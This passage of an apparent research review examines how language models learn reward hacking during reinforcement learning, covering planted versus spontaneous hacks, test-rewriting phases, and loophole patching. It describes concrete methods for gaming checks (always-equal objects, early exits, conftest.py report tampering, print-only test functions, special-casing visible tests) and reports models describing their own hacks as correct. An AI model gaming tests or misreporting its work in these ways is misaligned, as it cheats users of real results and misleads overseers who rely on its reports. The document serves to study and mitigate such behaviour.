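The model may have altered the first target by accident. It retypes the target in every rollout and could have copied in the value it had just computed. EleutherAI saw something similar when it fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, on examples of some exploits and tested it on other kinds. The reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in three of the four exploits at step 6, 62.5 percent of the 56 at step 15, and 17 percent of the 192 at step 44. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental. They also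 came from only a few of the exploit types. More complicated types, such as installing a profiling hook to read the expected answer out of the running program, did not appear until step 25 or later.

If reinforcement learning works the same way, it could begin by rewarding accidental exploits. EleutherAI's experiment can't establish that, because it trained the model to imitate examples, without any reward. The model may have learned the deliberate exploits directly from the examples, without building on the accidental ones.

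The Countdown comparison also has a weakness, because its two models differ in size as well as preparation, and the paper gives a breakdown for only one model of each kind. The 3B models in the dose experiment would make a better comparison. If Qwen2.5-3B rewrites the test after seeing examples but moves the target without them, the examples determine the form of the hack.

On other tasks, the examples have less influence on the form of the hack. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, again with an editable test file. The models mostly special-cased the visible tests. A second language model flagged 3 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions as hacks before any training and 38 percent after reinforcement learning. One flagged solution replaced a function for finding the largest divisor of a number with `return 1`,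 with a comment saying this would make the test pass. The model had apparently learned to target tests in general, and on a new task it used the simplest hack available.

### Hacks described in prompts and documents

A model can learn about a hack from a description, without an example to imitate. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described hacks to Claude models in prompts and synthetic documents, and trained the models in the company's own environments. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on open models (Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). In its coding environment, a model could hack the reward with the always-equal object, the early exit or the `conftest.py` trick.

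In one group of runs, the researchers described the three hacks in the system prompt and told the model not to use them. In the other, they used synthetic document fine-tuning. They generated about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts about the hacks and trained the models on them, then on 100,000 ordinary examples of instruction-following. They then left hacking out of the prompts during reinforcement learning.

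All four models (Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion) learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, under most of the settings tried. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack in either of its runs. Because of a configuration error, the team also ran the documents and prompt together, and all four models hacked in those runs.

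Before reinforcement learning, a model can know about a hack but almost never use it. When Golechha and colleagues asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models named one of the three hacks in 25 to 30 percent of answers, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models. On coding problems with no hint in the prompt, the document-trained models almost never used the hacks, and the original models never did. This small difference in use matters more for reinforcement learning than the difference in knowledge, because training can only reinforce a hack that the model tries.

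Even so, to get consistent hacking in the document runs, the researchers had to sample larger groups and loosen the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. Switching to harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent, also helped. Both results are what we would expect if exploits are rare.

GPT-OSS may have failed to learn from the documents because its earlier chat and safety training made the hacks too rare to be sampled without a reminder in the prompt, although the study did not test this. The GPT-OSS models were OpenAI's finished releases, while the Olmo models began from checkpoints that had not yet been through any such training. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure, because the document-trained GPT-OSS models used the hacks more often than the original ones when a prompt described them.

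Documents can change how often a model hacks without explaining any method. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on invented documents about Claude's character. One set portrayed Claude as a model that always hacks when it can, the other as one that never does, and neither contained a demonstration. On open-ended tasks such as writing a product review, a Claude Haiku model's hacking rate went from 4.1 percent to 7.2 percent after training on the first set, or to 2.9 percent after training on the second.

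The same study included a coding task in which the model could see the code that would grade its submission, including comments explaining that a submission could overwrite the test function. After training on the pro-hacking documents and some reinforcement learning on answer format only, the model tried to overwrite the function in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for a model not trained on the documents. The model trained on the documents succeeded in 0.03 percent of cases, and no other version succeeded. More realistic post-training reduced attempts to about zero.

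The researchers present these results as preliminary. The rates are tiny, but they would still matter in a training run. In 76,800 rollouts, the number Lyu and colleagues used, a success rate of 0.03 percent would produce about 23 working hacks to reinforce, while the model not trained on the documents might produce none. Hu, Wright and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on that task, but they ran it on a small scale for the open-ended tasks, with a grader that accepted hacks. Every model came to hack more, and those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often.

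### Same documents, different hacks

In the single-agent part of their 2026 study, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues used both methods on Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5-Coder models. Their 49,152 documents elaborated on seven statements, which named the same three hacks and called them misaligned. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary conversations, excluding any that mentioned the hacks. All four models learned to hack during the 500 steps of GRPO that followed.

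When the hacks were in the prompt, the models mainly used the early exit. When the models learned about the hacks from documents instead, Gemma and Llama favoured the early exit, and the larger Qwen model favoured `conftest.py`. The smaller Qwen model took up the early exit later and used it less. All the models read the same documents, so the text a model has read doesn't fully determine which hack it will use. Either something else about the model or chance in which hack the run sampled first must also contribute.

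Llama 3.1 8B learned the early exit here, although it resisted the hacking examples in *Countdown-Code*. Its resistance there was evidently specific to that task, those examples or that version of the model.

The two Qwen models also used special-casing, which the documents had not described, although two of the seven statements warn in general terms against shortcuts and trivial outputs. This crude hack grew in the same runs as the elaborate hacks that the researchers had planted. This is expected if models find special-casing easily by themselves but need outside knowledge for `conftest.py`. There is some indirect evidence that they need this knowledge. When Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning without the documents, other agents that read the trained agents' code picked up essentially none of the three planted hacks.

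### Models that can hack but rarely do

EleutherAI set out to study hacking that arises without being planted, but found it hard to produce. Each of its roughly 750 coding problems comes with a flawed checking program and a secure one, and the problem text includes a hint about the flaw, disguised as a specification, log or error message. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems, allowing one attempt or several, and varied the mix of loopholes and the training settings. In the run it describes, the gap between the two programs' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward.

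EleutherAI then tried supervised fine-tuning on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, and tested the models on 13 other kinds. When prompted to use exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited the flaw in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. So the two models were about equally able to hack, but fine-tuning had made only GPT-OSS much more likely to do so unprompted. EleutherAI suspects that the same low tendency to hack unprompted slowed its reinforcement learning runs.

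Qwen 3 models can still learn to hack. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda report that the smaller Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the tests in about 80 to 100 steps, with no examples or prompting. The difference may come from the variety of loopholes. Their model had only one exploit to learn, while in EleutherAI's problems each checking program has its own flaw. An exploit that works on one problem usually fails on the next, so each one has few chances to earn reward.

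A later EleutherAI experiment, described in the model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026), supports this explanation. EleutherAI trained Qwen3-8B on the UK institute's documents and about 3,000 of its own, which explained the flaws in EleutherAI's checking programs. When a prompt asked for hacks and described the flaw, the trained model exploited it in 2.1 percent of attempts, compared with 0.9 percent for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Within tens of steps of reinforcement learning, the model was exploiting flaws in nearly every attempt, but only on problem sets where three particular kinds of flaw were common.

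The ordinary model already exploited those three kinds most, in the same order. They involve overriding equality, returning an error code that the checker wrongly accepts, and supplying a validation function that approves everything. The documents made these familiar hacks more frequent. They also explained how to read the expected answers through side channels, which is harder, but the model did not start doing this. The documents also cut the model's honest success rate from 15.3 to 7.9 percent, which may have helped the hacks because fewer honest solutions competed with them.

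GPT-OSS looks like the more susceptible family in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment but the more resistant one in the UK institute's document runs. The two studies used different loopholes and prepared the models differently, so neither is a sound basis for ranking models by how prone they are to hacking.

### What a planted hack can show

Planting a hack is a good way to test whether its starting frequency matters. Lyu and colleagues did this with answers that fool a language model acting as a maths grader, such as a lone "{". Their starting model produced only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses. They mixed 14 kinds into the fine-tuning data at 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent each. To predict which kind would take over first, they multiplied how often the model wrote each kind by how often the grader accepted it. This prediction was correct in all 12 main runs where a takeover occurred, while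 predictions using only the grader's acceptance rate were correct in six. No takeover occurred in three runs without planted answers, but one occurred in each of the three matching runs with them.

A rare behaviour can spread even if it was not planted. When Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) secretly rewarded a small model for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about a forest, the share of stories containing the word rose from 0.16 percent to 48 percent in 100 steps. Deng and colleagues find that onset also depends on the training recipe and on chance, so a higher starting rate does not guarantee an earlier takeover.

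Planting a hack can't show how a model would have found it by itself. If the model already knows a finished exploit when the run starts, its first working hack will appear complete because the researchers supplied it that way, so the run can't show whether the hack would have developed gradually or all at once. Lyu and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiment, which they say does not model how such answers would emerge spontaneously. A planted hack may also prevent a gradual path that would otherwise have formed, because once it earns full reward, training does little to favour a cruder hack such as moving the target.

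The unplanted comparison runs provide only limited evidence. Six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* did not hack without planted examples, but they might have in longer runs or with more samples. Yudelson and Ivanov found that two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, did hack without planting. "Unplanted" also means only that the researchers added no examples of hacking, and the models may already have read some.

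The o4-mini examples are a special case, because the researchers had not meant to plant anything. Developers regularly fine-tune one model on the filtered output of another, so a hack that seems to originate in a company's training run could be inherited from an earlier model. The earlier model would have discovered the hack, perhaps during its own reinforcement learning, and the logs of the later run would contain no trace of that discovery.

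## Small models whose failed hacks came before working ones

Wu and Tang planted no hacks in their 2026 experiment, and their models wrote failed hacks before working ones. If elaborate hacks develop from crude ones, the progression should be visible in a run like this.

### Three phases in 200 steps

The two models were Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Wu and Tang chose them because they were from the last generation before developers routinely trained models with reinforcement learning on automatic tests, so any hacking should come from the experiment and not from earlier training. The tasks came from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each step used 16 problems with 16 rollouts each, so a run of 200 steps had 51,200 rollouts. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing all the tests. The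 model could also replace the test function by defining its own `run_tests()`, although the prompt contained no invitation to do so.

In the first ten steps, the models rewrote the test function but kept real assertions in it, and their own code failed them. Between about steps 10 and 25, they went back to honest attempts at the problems. From about step 25 they rewrote the function again, with `print` statements in place of the assertions, so it always passed. Wu and Tang call this return to hacking a rebound and saw the same pattern in both models across five random seeds.

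By the end of training, Phi hacked 99.9 percent of the test problems when it had write access, and Llama hacked 78.9 percent. When Wu and Tang took write access away, Phi solved only 1.2 percent of the LeetCode problems and Llama 1.9 percent. Copies trained without write access solved 15.2 and 6.8 percent, respectively. Phi could still program, scoring 57.3 percent on HumanEval compared with 68.2 percent for the copy trained without write access. The much steeper drop on LeetCode suggests that Phi had mostly stopped attempting to solve problems like those it trained on.

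### Ordinary tests with the assertions removed

For the `median` task, a rewrite from the first phase might look like this:

```python
def run_tests():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 3
    print("All tests passed.")
```

The second assertion is wrong (the median is 2.5), so a correct `median` function would fail it. A rewrite from the third phase needs only the last line:

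```python
def run_tests():
    print("All tests passed.")
```

Wu and Tang show one rollout per model from step 5 and one from step 100. Both test functions from step 5 make a few assertions and then print that the tests passed. Llama's function from step 100 contains only the print statement, which is a tiny change to the code.

The early functions don't look much like attempts to cheat. Llama's function checks the three worked examples that LeetCode gives for the problem, with the right answers, and its first assertion catches a real bug in the model's code. In Phi's function, the assertion that Wu and Tang mark as failing wrongly expects "abc" and "abdc" not to be one edit apart, even though inserting a "d" turns the first into the second. Programmers often put a few tests at the end of a script, and both models were presumably trained on many such scripts. These rollouts count as failed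 hacks because the model's function replaces the real one, regardless of what the model wrote in it.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Wu and Tang raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which is exactly the length of the first phase. The models had changed little by then, so the early rewrites were probably a habit they already had before the run.

Some of the rewriting in a similar environment may also come from confusion about the test function. In *Steering RL Training*, the prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show the function. A model could take this as a request to write one. The researchers also tried a prompt explaining that the function uses assertions and raises an error if a test fails. Qwen3-4B still learned to hack, but after training it did so in about 21 percent of cases, compared with 79 percent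 under the original prompt. The researchers ran this version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The models may have stopped rewriting the tests around step 10 because the rewrites lowered their reward. A rewrite helps only if the code is more likely to pass the new tests than the original ones. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes the later version of the Qwen environment, in which the model's function replaces the real tests completely. A correct program with one wrong assertion then earns 0.5 instead of 3.5. If Wu and Tang's harness works the same way, rewrites with real assertions could easily score lower than honest attempts, and training would make such rewrites rarer.

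Deng and colleagues use a different rule, which gives a program full reward if it passes either the real tests or the loophole check. A bad rewrite does not lower the reward under this rule, so if this explanation is right, their runs should show no retreat.

### Scarce honest reward

Wu and Tang argue that the rebound happens because honest attempts earn too little reward. In one of their two tests of this, they trained the models on easier problems, and Phi stayed honest but Llama still rebounded. This result only partly fits their argument, although problems that are easy for Phi may still be hard for Llama, which solved fewer than half as many LeetCode problems as Phi after honest training.

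They also limited how many correct rollouts could count towards an update, and the rebound came earlier. This is the better evidence because only the reward for correct solutions changed, while the problems and the loophole stayed the same.

Khalifa and colleagues report that in the models they fine-tuned first, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheating began as the true reward fell. This timing alone can't establish what caused the cheating. The cheating could easily have caused the fall, since a rollout that overrides the test usually leaves the puzzle unsolved.

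Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty separately, with ten seeds per condition. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B, solved about 20 percent of the hard problem set and 49 percent of the easy one. All ten runs on the hard set learned to hack, compared with six of ten on the easy set, where hacking also started about 70 steps later on average. Part of that delay may arise because they count a run as hacking only when hacks outnumber correct solutions, and the model solves more of the easy problems. But extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed the hack rates very little, so the easier problems probably did more than delay hacking.

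The formula for GRPO's advantage predicts such an effect. If a fraction q of a group passes honestly and a single hack also passes, the hack's advantage is roughly √((1 − q)/q), which is 2.0 when q is 20 percent and 1.0 when q is 49 percent. Each hack on the easy set is therefore reinforced about half as strongly as one on the harder set, assuming that every problem has the average solve rate. Limiting the number of correct rollouts that count lowers q, which increases each hack's advantage.

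*Kevin* (2025) gives the same explanation for hacking in a different task, writing CUDA kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips). An early version used a 7-billion-parameter model, which often copied the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. *Kevin* suggests these copies were probably the only rollouts that earned any reward. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but it still hacked sometimes, rewriting the simple operations and leaving unchanged the ones that needed a lot of computation. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models that had already finished training also hacked more on harder versions of most of the puzzles.

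If the scarcity of correct rollouts matters, the order of the problems should too. Wong and colleagues recommend easier problems or a curriculum to reduce hacking, but Deng and colleagues find that starting with the easy problems brings hacking on earlier than many other orderings do. They suggest this happens because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct rollouts remain to compete with a hack the model has already found. So making the whole problem set easier is probably safer than saving the hard problems for the end.

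Wu and Tang's own remedy also adjusts the advantage, lowering it for rollouts in which the model's internal activations resemble those for text about taking shortcuts. The stronger version reduced the hack rate from 99.9 to 24.9 percent for Phi and from 78.9 to 15.1 percent for Llama.

### Whether the failed hack led to the working one

A working hack can spread quickly because honest solutions rarely earn reward, but it has to occur in some rollout first. By the definition used here, the working hack in Wu and Tang's runs arose by a jump rather than a graded path, even though failed rewrites came first and differ from the working ones by only a few lines. A failed rewrite earned no more than a failed honest solution, so the reward did not favour it. Failed rewrites also became rarer before working ones took over, which doesn't fit a graded path.

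The starting model may already have written both kinds of test function, mostly with assertions but occasionally with only a print statement. Training would make the kind with assertions rarer, because it often fails. The print-only kind passes whenever the code compiles, so it would become more common, but slowly at first because it starts out rare. Total rewriting would then fall and later rise, as Wu and Tang observed, without the model inventing the print-only kind during training or revising the other kind into it.

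The paper's examples are too few to settle this. Neither of the two rollouts from step 5 contains a print-only function, but a run has 2,560 rollouts in its first ten steps. Two other results make the selection account more likely. First, when Wu and Tang gave write access to the models that had trained without it, Phi hacked 2.5 percent of the problems and Llama 1.9 percent, although training had never rewarded a hack. At those rates, a step of 256 rollouts would contain five or six hacks. Some of these might not be print-only, and the starting models may have had different rates, but working rewrites were evidently not rare for these models.

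The rebound also occurred regularly across runs. If one in 10,000 rollouts had contained a working rewrite, each run would have had a 47 percent chance of producing one in its first 25 steps. The chance of all ten runs doing so would have been less than one in a thousand. If the rebound began near step 25 in every run, either working rewrites were fairly common from the start or training had made them more common by then.

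Deng and colleagues describe a clearer case of selection in another environment, where the prompt shows the example tests and passing them is enough for full reward. Early on, most rollouts that passed only those tests were ordinary incorrect programs. Far fewer clearly special-cased the tests, as did a function for counting the ways to colour a grid that returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. Special-casing still came to dominate. It should earn more on average than writing buggy programs, which pass the examples only by luck, because it works on almost any problem with visible examples. The print-only function has the same advantage over a function with real assertions.

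Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase helped refine the later hack, but their results give some reason to doubt this. The working hacks at step 100 show little sign of better programming. For example, Llama's solution is supposed to count the swaps needed to rearrange a string, but it can only return 0 or −1. Limiting the reward for honest solutions also made the rebound come earlier, when it should have delayed the rebound if the hack depended on honest practice. Honest practice might still have taught the models something less visible, such as what makes a test fail. Consistent with this, Beigi and colleagues find that hacking appears only in models with measurable knowledge of the evaluator. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could count print-only functions in the first ten steps, or sample the starting models several thousand times on the same prompts.

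Qwen3-4B learned the same kind of hack without an early phase of failed attempts, so such a phase is not necessary. Before training, working and failed rewrites together made up only 0.09 percent of its rollouts, and in *Steering RL Training* the failed attempts increased alongside the working ones.

The Qwen runs do contain a different intermediate form. In some rollouts, the model solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function with its own. These rollouts earned the same full reward as honest solutions, so training could reinforce replacing the test function along with solving the problem. After training, 14 percent of the model's answers still did both, and late in some runs plain hacks took their place. When the researchers removed every successful hack from the updates, attempts to replace the test function still became more common. A likely reason is that correct solutions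 with their own tests still earned reward.

From there, small steps could lead to the working hack. The model writes correct code with a few tests of its own. Sometimes the code has a bug that those tests miss, and it still earns full reward. Tests that check only the examples in the problem statement miss more bugs, and a test function that checks nothing misses all of them. Each change makes full reward more likely on problems the model can't solve. Wong and colleagues saw most of these forms, including test functions that check only the examples and ones that contain only a bare `return`. If the example-only functions became common before the bare `return`, Qwen's hack would be a better candidate for gradual development than the rebound in Phi and Llama.

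## What models learn about the tests before they hack them often

Wu and Tang suggested that honest practice had taught their models something about the tests, but they recorded only what the models wrote. Beigi, Jin and Huang measured both what the model knew and what it did in the same run. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open programming model with 14 billion parameters, on programming problems with partial credit. They planted three loopholes, which allowed the always-equal object, the early exit and the `conftest.py` trick. The true reward came from a fuller evaluation, and they counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the training tests and less than 0.1 on the full ones.

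### Three questions about the same programs

Throughout training, the researchers asked the model their three questions about a fixed set of finished programs to test whether it could judge correctness, predict what limited tests would accept and explain an exploit. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as showing the ability. An ability crossed its threshold when about a quarter of the answers showed it.

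| Training step | Observation |
|---|---|
| 20 | The model solves a sorting task honestly |
| 27 | Judging correctness crosses its threshold |
| 40 | The model returns an always-equal object on the same sorting task |
| 47 | Predicting what the tests accept crosses its threshold |
| about 100 | Honest success peaks at 0.49 |
| 103 | Explaining an exploit crosses its threshold |
| 164 | Sustained hacking begins (a quarter of rollouts at two consecutive evaluations) |

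The three abilities appear in the order we would expect if the model were gradually developing a hack, but the order is partly due to the questions. A model can't explain how a program gets past the tests without some idea of what the tests check, so the third ability would probably come last in any training that made the model better at reading code.

The first ability, judging correctness, also involves less than its name suggests, because the marking scheme rewards a clear verdict with task-specific reasons whether or not the verdict is right. The model crossed the threshold for this ability at step 27, but at step 40 its reasoning still treated 82 percent of a fixed set of hacked programs as correct solutions. Human annotators agreed with the two judge models on 92 percent of 600 audited examples, which suggests that the judges applied the scheme reliably but doesn't show that the model's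 verdicts were right.

The third question helps the model a lot by raising the possibility that a program could pass limited tests while failing the task. The program the model is shown may also already contain the hack. Explaining a finished hack with this help is much easier than thinking of one while coding. About a third of the exploit recognition revealed by direct questions was missing from the reasoning the model wrote during its own attempts.

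This knowledge predicts later hacking, which is the better evidence that it matters. Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of hacked programs for which all three answers got at least 4. The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking began. They compared 200 saved checkpoints from before that point. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5 percent of the time, those with high scores were hacking 37 percent of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time but had low scores were hacking only 25 percent of the time after the same interval.

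The comparison is striking, but the group below 5 percent covers a wide range of hack rates. In the simple model of how a hack spreads, a hack at 4 percent starts spreading rapidly about ten times sooner than one at 0.4 percent. If the checkpoints with high scores were mostly near the top of that range, some of the score's predictive power would come from the hack rate. The score also rises with training time, so it may partly reflect how far a run has progressed.

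Models that know more about the tests don't always hack them more. Among models trained in the same way, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had the highest combined score, 0.82, but its hack rate was 0.48, lower than that of the other instruction-tuned models. The base version scored 0.65 and hacked about as often. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10 and had a hack rate of 0.08. So a model seems to need some understanding of the tests to hack them often, but once it has that understanding, its hack rate depends on other factors, perhaps including its earlier safety training.

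*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a partial parallel in a much larger model. During part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training, the model reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded and searched its environment more often for a presumed grader. In one test scenario, this reasoning increased while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Successful reward hacking remained very low across all the training environments during this period, though these results don't show whether reasoning about the grader would have led to hacking later.

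### Programs that do part of the job

Between honest solutions and open hacks, Beigi and colleagues found a third kind of program, which passes the training tests but only some of the full ones. They call these programs narrow-honest. For the `median` task from earlier, a narrow solution might be:

```python
def median(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]
```

This program is right for every list of odd length and wrong for most lists of even length. If the training tests include only odd lengths, it earns full reward. With one even-length list among ten tests, it would probably still earn 0.9, because a program gets credit for each test it passes.

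Early in the run, fully correct programs were more common than narrow ones. Their share fell as narrow programs spread, and then open hacking became the most common. The pass rate on the training tests rose to 0.86, while honest success fell from its peak of 0.49 to 0.12 and the hack rate approached 0.65. If all three figures count programs in the same way, that leaves only about 9 percent of programs as narrow solutions by the end. The graded refinement account predicts this pattern, in which one form spreads and then gives way to the next.

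The rewards fit that account less well. A narrow solution that passes all the training tests already earns full reward, so a hack has an advantage only on problems where the model's programs still fail some tests. The two kinds of program also have little code in common. Adding an always-equal object to the narrow `median` function would mean abandoning the calculation, since the object passes the tests whatever the function computes.

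In at least this example, the hack also appeared too early to have grown out of the later shift towards narrow programs. The always-equal object appeared by step 40, when fully correct programs were still dominant, and honest success kept improving for another 60 steps. A simpler reading is that weak tests let both narrow solutions and hacks pass, and the narrow solutions spread first because the model could already write them easily. Many of them would be ordinary programs with a mistake that the tests miss.

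One experiment does suggest a closer connection. The researchers identified directions in the model's activations corresponding to the three abilities, then removed them while the model was working. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without an exploitable evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But narrow solutions also became less common, and ordinary failures became more common. Removing the model's knowledge of the tests shouldn't have made narrow solutions rarer if they were only mistakes. Perhaps the model had begun to aim at what the tests would probably check, and used the same knowledge when it hacked. Narrow solutions would then be a step towards hacking in what the model understood, even though the code for the hacks came from elsewhere.

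### A finished hack before the understanding

The sorting task is the study's closest thing to a record of how one hack developed. When the model returns the always-equal object, it at first presents the output as correct in its reasoning. Later it becomes unsure, and eventually it acknowledges that the output fails the task but will pass the tests.

The hack was already complete at step 40, while the model's reasoning about it was still developing. That was 63 steps before the model's ability to explain exploits crossed its threshold and 124 steps before sustained hacking. The example looks like a jump followed by slow spread, with understanding growing alongside. The equations for a rare exploit also predict a wait of that length. However, this is only one example, and it was probably chosen because it illustrates the change well. The model also wrote many rollouts between steps 20 and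 40, and these could include an earlier, clumsier version of the object.

A model could write an always-equal object before it could explain one, because such objects are an ordinary part of Python testing. The standard library includes one, `ANY`, which programmers use when a test shouldn't depend on a particular value. A model could reproduce this pattern in the wrong place without any plan to cheat, and the reward would then make this misuse more common.

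The change in the model's reasoning also shows up on the fixed set of hacked programs, where the share that the model acknowledged as wrong rose from 11 percent at step 40 to 34 percent at step 80, 52 percent at step 140 and 74 percent at step 200. EleutherAI saw a similar shift in its fine-tuning experiment, where the early exploits looked accidental. When words such as "exploit" or "cheat" occurred in the reasoning, the median position of the first such word moved from 99 percent of the way through at step 6 to 41 percent at step 44. By then the model was often thinking about the exploit well before it wrote the final code.

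A model's account of its own hack isn't a reliable measure of what it understands, though. In their study of hacks passing between agents, Hu and colleagues questioned a Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model that had learned to hack despite a prompt describing hacks as misaligned. The model correctly identified an early exit as a hack when asked factual questions, but when asked about its own code, it often said that the same line prevented hacking. Training had strengthened this tendency. So when the 14-billion-parameter model called its hack correct at step 40, it may not have understood what the object did, or it may have been excusing the hack. Using fixed programs reduces this ambiguity a little, because the model was not necessarily judging its own work.

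It is still unclear whether understanding a hack helps it spread or results from its spread. As hacks become more common, the model gets more practice with them and could learn to explain them as a result. But a model that understands why an always-equal object works can also use it on new problems and is less likely to get the details wrong. The experiment on internal activations supports the idea that understanding contributes somewhat to the spread, at least late in training. Gradual development would then have a modest role, making a finished hack more reliable and more widely used without changing its form.

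### Closing the loopholes and opening them again

At step 180, when the hack rate was about 0.40, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training each copy under a different reward. They did not tell the model that the reward had changed.

In three of the copies, the researchers closed two of the loopholes and left the third open, with a different one open in each copy. Sixty steps later, the hack rate using the open loophole was 0.61 for always-equal objects, 0.54 for `conftest.py`, and 0.49 for the early exit. That loophole accounted for 85 to 91 percent of all hacks in each copy. The model's explanations of the trick that still worked improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of that trick rose.

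The model could hardly have turned one of these tricks into another by small edits, because a class that redefines equality shares almost no code with a file that changes test reports. More likely, the model was already writing all three tricks at least occasionally by step 180, and training increased the one that still earned reward. If so, closing a loophole selects among existing hacks rather than forcing the model to design a new one.

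Lyu and colleagues did a comparable experiment with their maths graders, in four runs where a rule rejected one kind of grader-fooling answer from the start. In two runs, they blocked the kind that the grader accepted most readily, and the same kind came to dominate as before. In the other two, they blocked the previously dominant kind, and another replaced it with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Their method for predicting the dominant kind before training was right in three of the four runs. The model didn't have to devise a new kind of answer here either, but the result was partly built in because the researchers had planted all the alternatives during fine-tuning.

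Patches that leave an exploit's mechanism open can produce something closer to refinement. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied models that look for loopholes in simulated rule systems, including ones for pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. Over 100 rounds of training and patching, later exploits often kept the same mechanism but adapted to the wording of the new rules. Many of the patches had blocked only the visible form of the exploit, so a small change was enough to get around them. Beigi and colleagues closed the mechanism itself, so a slightly altered always-equal object would not have worked afterwards, and refinement had little chance to appear even if the model was capable of it.

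Their experiment also came too late in training to test whether one hack depends on another. Even if a simpler hack had originally helped the `conftest.py` trick develop, the model could still have used the trick at step 180 after the simpler hack was removed. To test for this dependence, researchers would have to close the simpler loophole at step 0 and see whether and when the `conftest.py` trick appeared.

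The researchers trained another copy of the model on the true reward. Its hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, while honest success recovered towards 0.49. The combined knowledge score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the original reward with its loopholes. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear in the original training. This rebound followed a deliberate change in the reward, unlike the one in Wu and Tang's runs.

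Beigi and colleagues connect the fast return to the knowledge that had survived, but the starting hack rate may explain it just as well. In the equation for a single hack without normalisation, a growth constant that takes the hack from 3 to 25 percent in 22 steps would take it from about 0.4 to 25 percent in 164 steps. With normalisation, the starting rate would have to be about 0.1 percent. Both rates are plausible for a model at the start of training, so the difference in starting rate could account for the whole speedup.

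The calculation is rough, and it may understate how much the surviving knowledge sped up the return of hacking. Honest solutions were earning more reward at the restart than at step 0, which should have reduced each hack's advantage and slowed its return. Some of the 3 percent may also have been ordinary bad programs that happened to meet the definition of a hack. Still, the speed of the return alone isn't strong evidence that understanding drives hacking.

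A hack can become rare without reverting to its simpler early form, which makes training logs easy to misread. The logs of the last stage alone would show a nearly honest model that adopted a fully developed hack in 22 steps, with no simpler version before it. The hack would seem to be a sudden discovery, although the model had discovered it more than 200 steps earlier. Golechha and colleagues saw hacking disappear and return in some long runs without any change to the reward function. The reward collapsed to nearly zero, and the model then learned to hack again, more robustly. They have no explanation for this.

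Beigi and colleagues also trained a copy on random rewards, and its knowledge score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps. They conclude that the knowledge persists only under a consistent reward. But hack-like programs made up only 4 to 7 percent of this copy's output, even though a random reward gives hacks no disadvantage on average. The random updates may therefore have been damaging the model more generally, and the loss of knowledge could have been part of that damage.

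### What the model may have known already

The model had probably read about all three tricks before reinforcement learning began. Hu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model before reinforcement learning, using questions that offered two descriptions of each trick, and it identified all three as hacks. Recognising the right description is easier than producing one. Golechha and colleagues found that models use such tricks unprompted even more rarely than they name them.

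The ability to explain exploits, which crossed its threshold at step 103, may therefore consist largely of old knowledge that the model had become more likely to apply. If so, the training run shows a gradual rise in the use of that knowledge, and we can learn little from it about how a model would work out an unfamiliar exploit. Models can clearly arrive at these particular tricks without instruction, since Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that models no one had told about the hacks used both always-equal classes and early exits.

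But prior knowledge doesn't guarantee that a run will find the hacks. Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with the same three loopholes but without the documents that described them. That model rarely passed even the exploitable tests, whether by honest work or by hacking. Their problems were harder, and they rewarded the model only for passing every test. Because honest solutions rarely earned reward, training should have favored any working hack that the model sampled, so such hacks were probably very rare in that run.

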